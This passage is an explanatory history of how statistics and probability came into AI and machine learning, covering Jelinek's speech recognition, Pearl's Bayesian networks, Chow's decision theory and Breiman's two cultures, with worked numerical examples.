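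This method needs a lot of text, which was hard to find in machine-readable form. Haigh reports that IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents it had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though each sentence took a mainframe all night. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. The group extended the approach to translation in the late 1980s, and by about 1992 statistical parsing had displaced handwritten rules in mainstream language research.

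Jelinek's speech recognition project at IBM is the clearest case of data succeeding where expertise had failed. However, it outperformed rules that people had written, not rules that a program had learned. Michalski and Quinlan, who worked on learning rules, also wanted to replace interviews with experts with examples. IBM's method also needed more data than most other subjects could supply. Meta-DENDRAL had only a handful of spectra, too few for a method based on counting. Nobody at IBM thought of Jelinek's project as AI, which may have delayed its influence on AI researchers.

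### A calculus for uncertain knowledge

Judea Pearl, of the University of California, Los Angeles, challenged the use of logic to represent knowledge. Expert systems could already express uncertainty. MYCIN, for example, attached "certainty factors" to its conclusions, but Haigh describes the rules for calculating such figures as arbitrary. Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) replaced these rules with *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which each node is a variable and each arrow marks a direct dependence.

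Mitchell's example has three variables: whether a patient smokes, whether the patient has lung cancer, and whether an X-ray is abnormal. If smoking affects the X-ray only through cancer, the probability of any combination is:

P(smoking, cancer, X-ray) = P(smoking) × P(cancer | smoking) × P(X-ray | cancer)

Suppose that a fifth of the patients smoke, that 5 per cent of smokers and 0.5 per cent of non-smokers have cancer, and that the X-ray is abnormal for 90 per cent of patients with cancer and 10 per cent of those without. The network then gives these probabilities of cancer:

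| What the doctor knows | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1.4% |
| the X-ray is abnormal | 11% |
| the X-ray is abnormal and the patient smokes | 32% |
| the X-ray is abnormal and the patient does not smoke | 4% |

In plain logic, "an abnormal X-ray means cancer" is simply false, and a program that discards it loses useful evidence.

The arrows also keep the calculation manageable. A full table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no variables has over a million entries. If no variable depends directly on more than three others, a network needs at most 160 numbers. The AI researcher Stuart Russell compared Pearl's achievement to that of George Boole, who developed an algebra for logic. Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, first published in 1995, gave probabilistic methods special attention and became the standard undergraduate text.

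Of all the proposed causes, Pearl's networks best explain why researchers who cared about explicit knowledge accepted probability. They explain less of the change in machine learning, because Pearl expected human experts to define the relationships. Daphne Koller of Stanford and others later developed many of the algorithms for learning such networks from data. Koller told Mitchell that she valued the networks because most real problems are not a list of attributes with a single answer. A photograph may show a dog, a Frisbee and three children building a sandcastle, and a program should use the connections between them. The networks thus restored, in probabilistic form, some of the structure that attribute tables had removed.

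### More data, and more mistakes in it

*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes the rise of learning from examples to better databases, the internet and an abundance of recorded transactions. Computing was also becoming cheaper, and by the early 1990s researchers no longer needed a mainframe for the kind of work Jelinek's group had done.

More data and faster computers explain the later growth of statistical methods better than their arrival. The comparisons of decision trees, neural networks and statistical classifiers around 1989 mostly used tables of a few hundred rows, and the web did not yet exist. Faster computers also helped logical learners, which must search large numbers of hypotheses.

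But when data contains errors, having more of it favours estimation over exact logic. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong, independently of each other, a table of 100 rows has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors, but a table of 1,000 rows has only about one chance in 23,000. A program that must fit every row is therefore almost certain to fail, or to learn mistakes, on a large table. An estimated proportion becomes more reliable with more data. For a proportion near one half, the margin of error falls from about 10 percentage points with 100 cases to 1 point with 10,000. Noise alone had only required logical programs to add a few tests, but large databases made exact logic less practical and estimation more so.

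### Was early AI free of statistics?

Haigh wrote his column partly in reply to the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for artificial intelligence. Haigh objected that the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s "owed nothing whatsoever to statistics or probability". Mitchell similarly calls machine learning before the 1990s "pretty much statistics free".

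In *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek (2020) traces today's methods to a different community, the pattern-recognition researchers of the 1950s and 1960s. Much of their research concerned reading printed and handwritten characters. In 1955 Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described a program for telling the letter A from the letter O. They looked for measurements that separated the labelled examples and would also work on new letters, rather than defining an ideal A.

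Two years later C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, applied statistical decision theory to character recognition. Abraham Wald had developed this theory to choose between actions with uncertain results. Chow pointed out that some mistakes matter more than others. Reading a 4 as an asterisk may do little harm, because somebody will notice, but reading it as a 9 may go undetected. He therefore assigned a *loss* to each possible outcome, including a refusal to answer, and had the machine choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

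For example, suppose a misread digit counts as a loss of 20 and passing the character to a clerk counts as a loss of 1. If a smudged character is a 4 with probability 0.90, reading it as a 4 has an expected loss of 0.10 × 20 = 2, so the machine should pass it to the clerk. If the probability is 0.97, the expected loss is 0.6, and the machine should read it as a 4. The two choices have equal expected loss when the probability is 0.95.

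Chow's work shows that the statistical approach to classification was available before Samuel published his first checkers paper. In 1962 Norman Abramson and David Braverman described recognition as learning the statistical characteristics of each class from labelled cases, an approach now called supervised learning. Some of these researchers also tested their methods on data not used in training. In the late 1960s John Munson's group at the Stanford Research Institute trained a program on characters handwritten by twelve people, and it correctly classified 80 per cent of the characters written by four others.

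Not all pattern recognition was statistical, though. According to Mendon-Plasek, many of the engineers who built reading machines ignored the theory until the early 1970s. They saw no need for theorems if a machine could read the customer's forms. They also worked largely in company laboratories on particular military problems, while the leading AI groups worked at universities with generous grants from the Pentagon's research agency. This helps explain why pattern recognition and AI researchers both studied learning for twenty years with little contact.

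Haigh and Mendon-Plasek disagree less than their different emphases suggest. Haigh is describing what dominated AI, and he cites Mendon-Plasek on the separate community outside it. But the three senses of "statistical" show that "nothing whatsoever" is too strong even for learning programs within AI.

| Method | Needs a random sample? | Uses probabilities? | Main test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
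| Samuel's checkers program | no | running correlations and counts, but no probabilities | games won; later, agreement with expert moves |
| Perceptron | not for the limit on mistakes | in Rosenblatt's theory, but not in the output | correct responses, including to new images |
| Version spaces | no | no | reaching a single hypothesis |
| ID3 | no | class proportions, to choose tests | fit to a complete table; later, accuracy on unseen cases |
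| FOIL | no | proportions of positive tuples, to choose conditions | finding a known definition; accuracy on unseen cases in two tasks |

Samuel's program, ID3 and FOIL all relied on counting, so symbolic learning already used numbers before 1990. None of the five required a random sample. The larger change was the assumption, central to Valiant's theory, that training examples and future cases come from the same source.

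### Which kind of statistics?

Statisticians were themselves divided into what Breiman called "two cultures" in 2001. One assumes that a particular random process generated the data and estimates its parameters, while the other treats the process as unknown and looks for an algorithm that predicts well. Jones (2018), in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, traces the predictive culture to engineers and applied statisticians who worked at the edges of academic statistics, often with military money. Breiman was one of them. In the 1970s he predicted pollution in Los Angeles for the Environmental Protection Agency and identified ships from their profiles for what he called "spook agencies".

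Vapnik called a statistician who models how the data arose a realist, since the model is supposed to reflect a law of nature. He called one who only wants a function that predicts well an instrumentalist, for whom the function is a tool. Machine learning took much more from the predictive culture than from the modeling culture. Support vector machines and boosted trees do not start from a model of how the data arose, so they would not count as statistical under Michie and colleagues' 1994 definition, which required an explicit probability model. They are still statistical because their users treat the examples as a sample and measure the error on new cases.

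This choice made the models harder to understand. Breiman himself called a combination of many predictors "almost inscrutable". Michalski had wanted rules that a person could read. Each tree in a random forest is readable, but the combined vote of several hundred trees is not. Pearl, whose networks had helped make probability respectable in AI, later dismissed much of current AI as "just fitting a curve to data".

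The range of problems also narrowed. Langley's 1986 editorial had listed among the field's concerns learning grammars, search strategies and analogies, making scientific discoveries, and modelling human learning. Most of these do not fit a table of labelled examples. Richard Sutton told Mitchell that the field had narrowed earlier, towards pattern recognition and supervised learning, and had pushed aside learning from reward and punishment, which Turing had proposed in 1950. Harry Klopf, an outsider to the field, objected to this loss, and Sutton and Andrew Barto took up his complaint and developed reinforcement learning.

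By the 1990s, according to *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* (2025), it was clear that the principles of machine learning and statistics were closely related, if not identical. Many researchers were slow to accept this. Michael Jordan, who worked in both fields at Berkeley, is the guest in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning Meets Statistics with Michael I. Jordan* (2026). In a recording that Mitchell played in his lecture, Jordan recalled annoying colleagues by denying that machine learning was a brand new field. He called the fields "two sides of the same coin", with machine learning more concerned with building systems that work and statistics with whether one can trust the answer.

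Jordan thinks machine learning still neglects some of what statisticians know. For example, people often use learning methods whose probabilities are not *calibrated*. If a calibrated program gives each of 100 patients an 80 per cent chance of recovery, about 80 of them should recover. A program can classify most patients correctly and still be badly calibrated, and a held-out test that counts only right and wrong answers will not reveal this.
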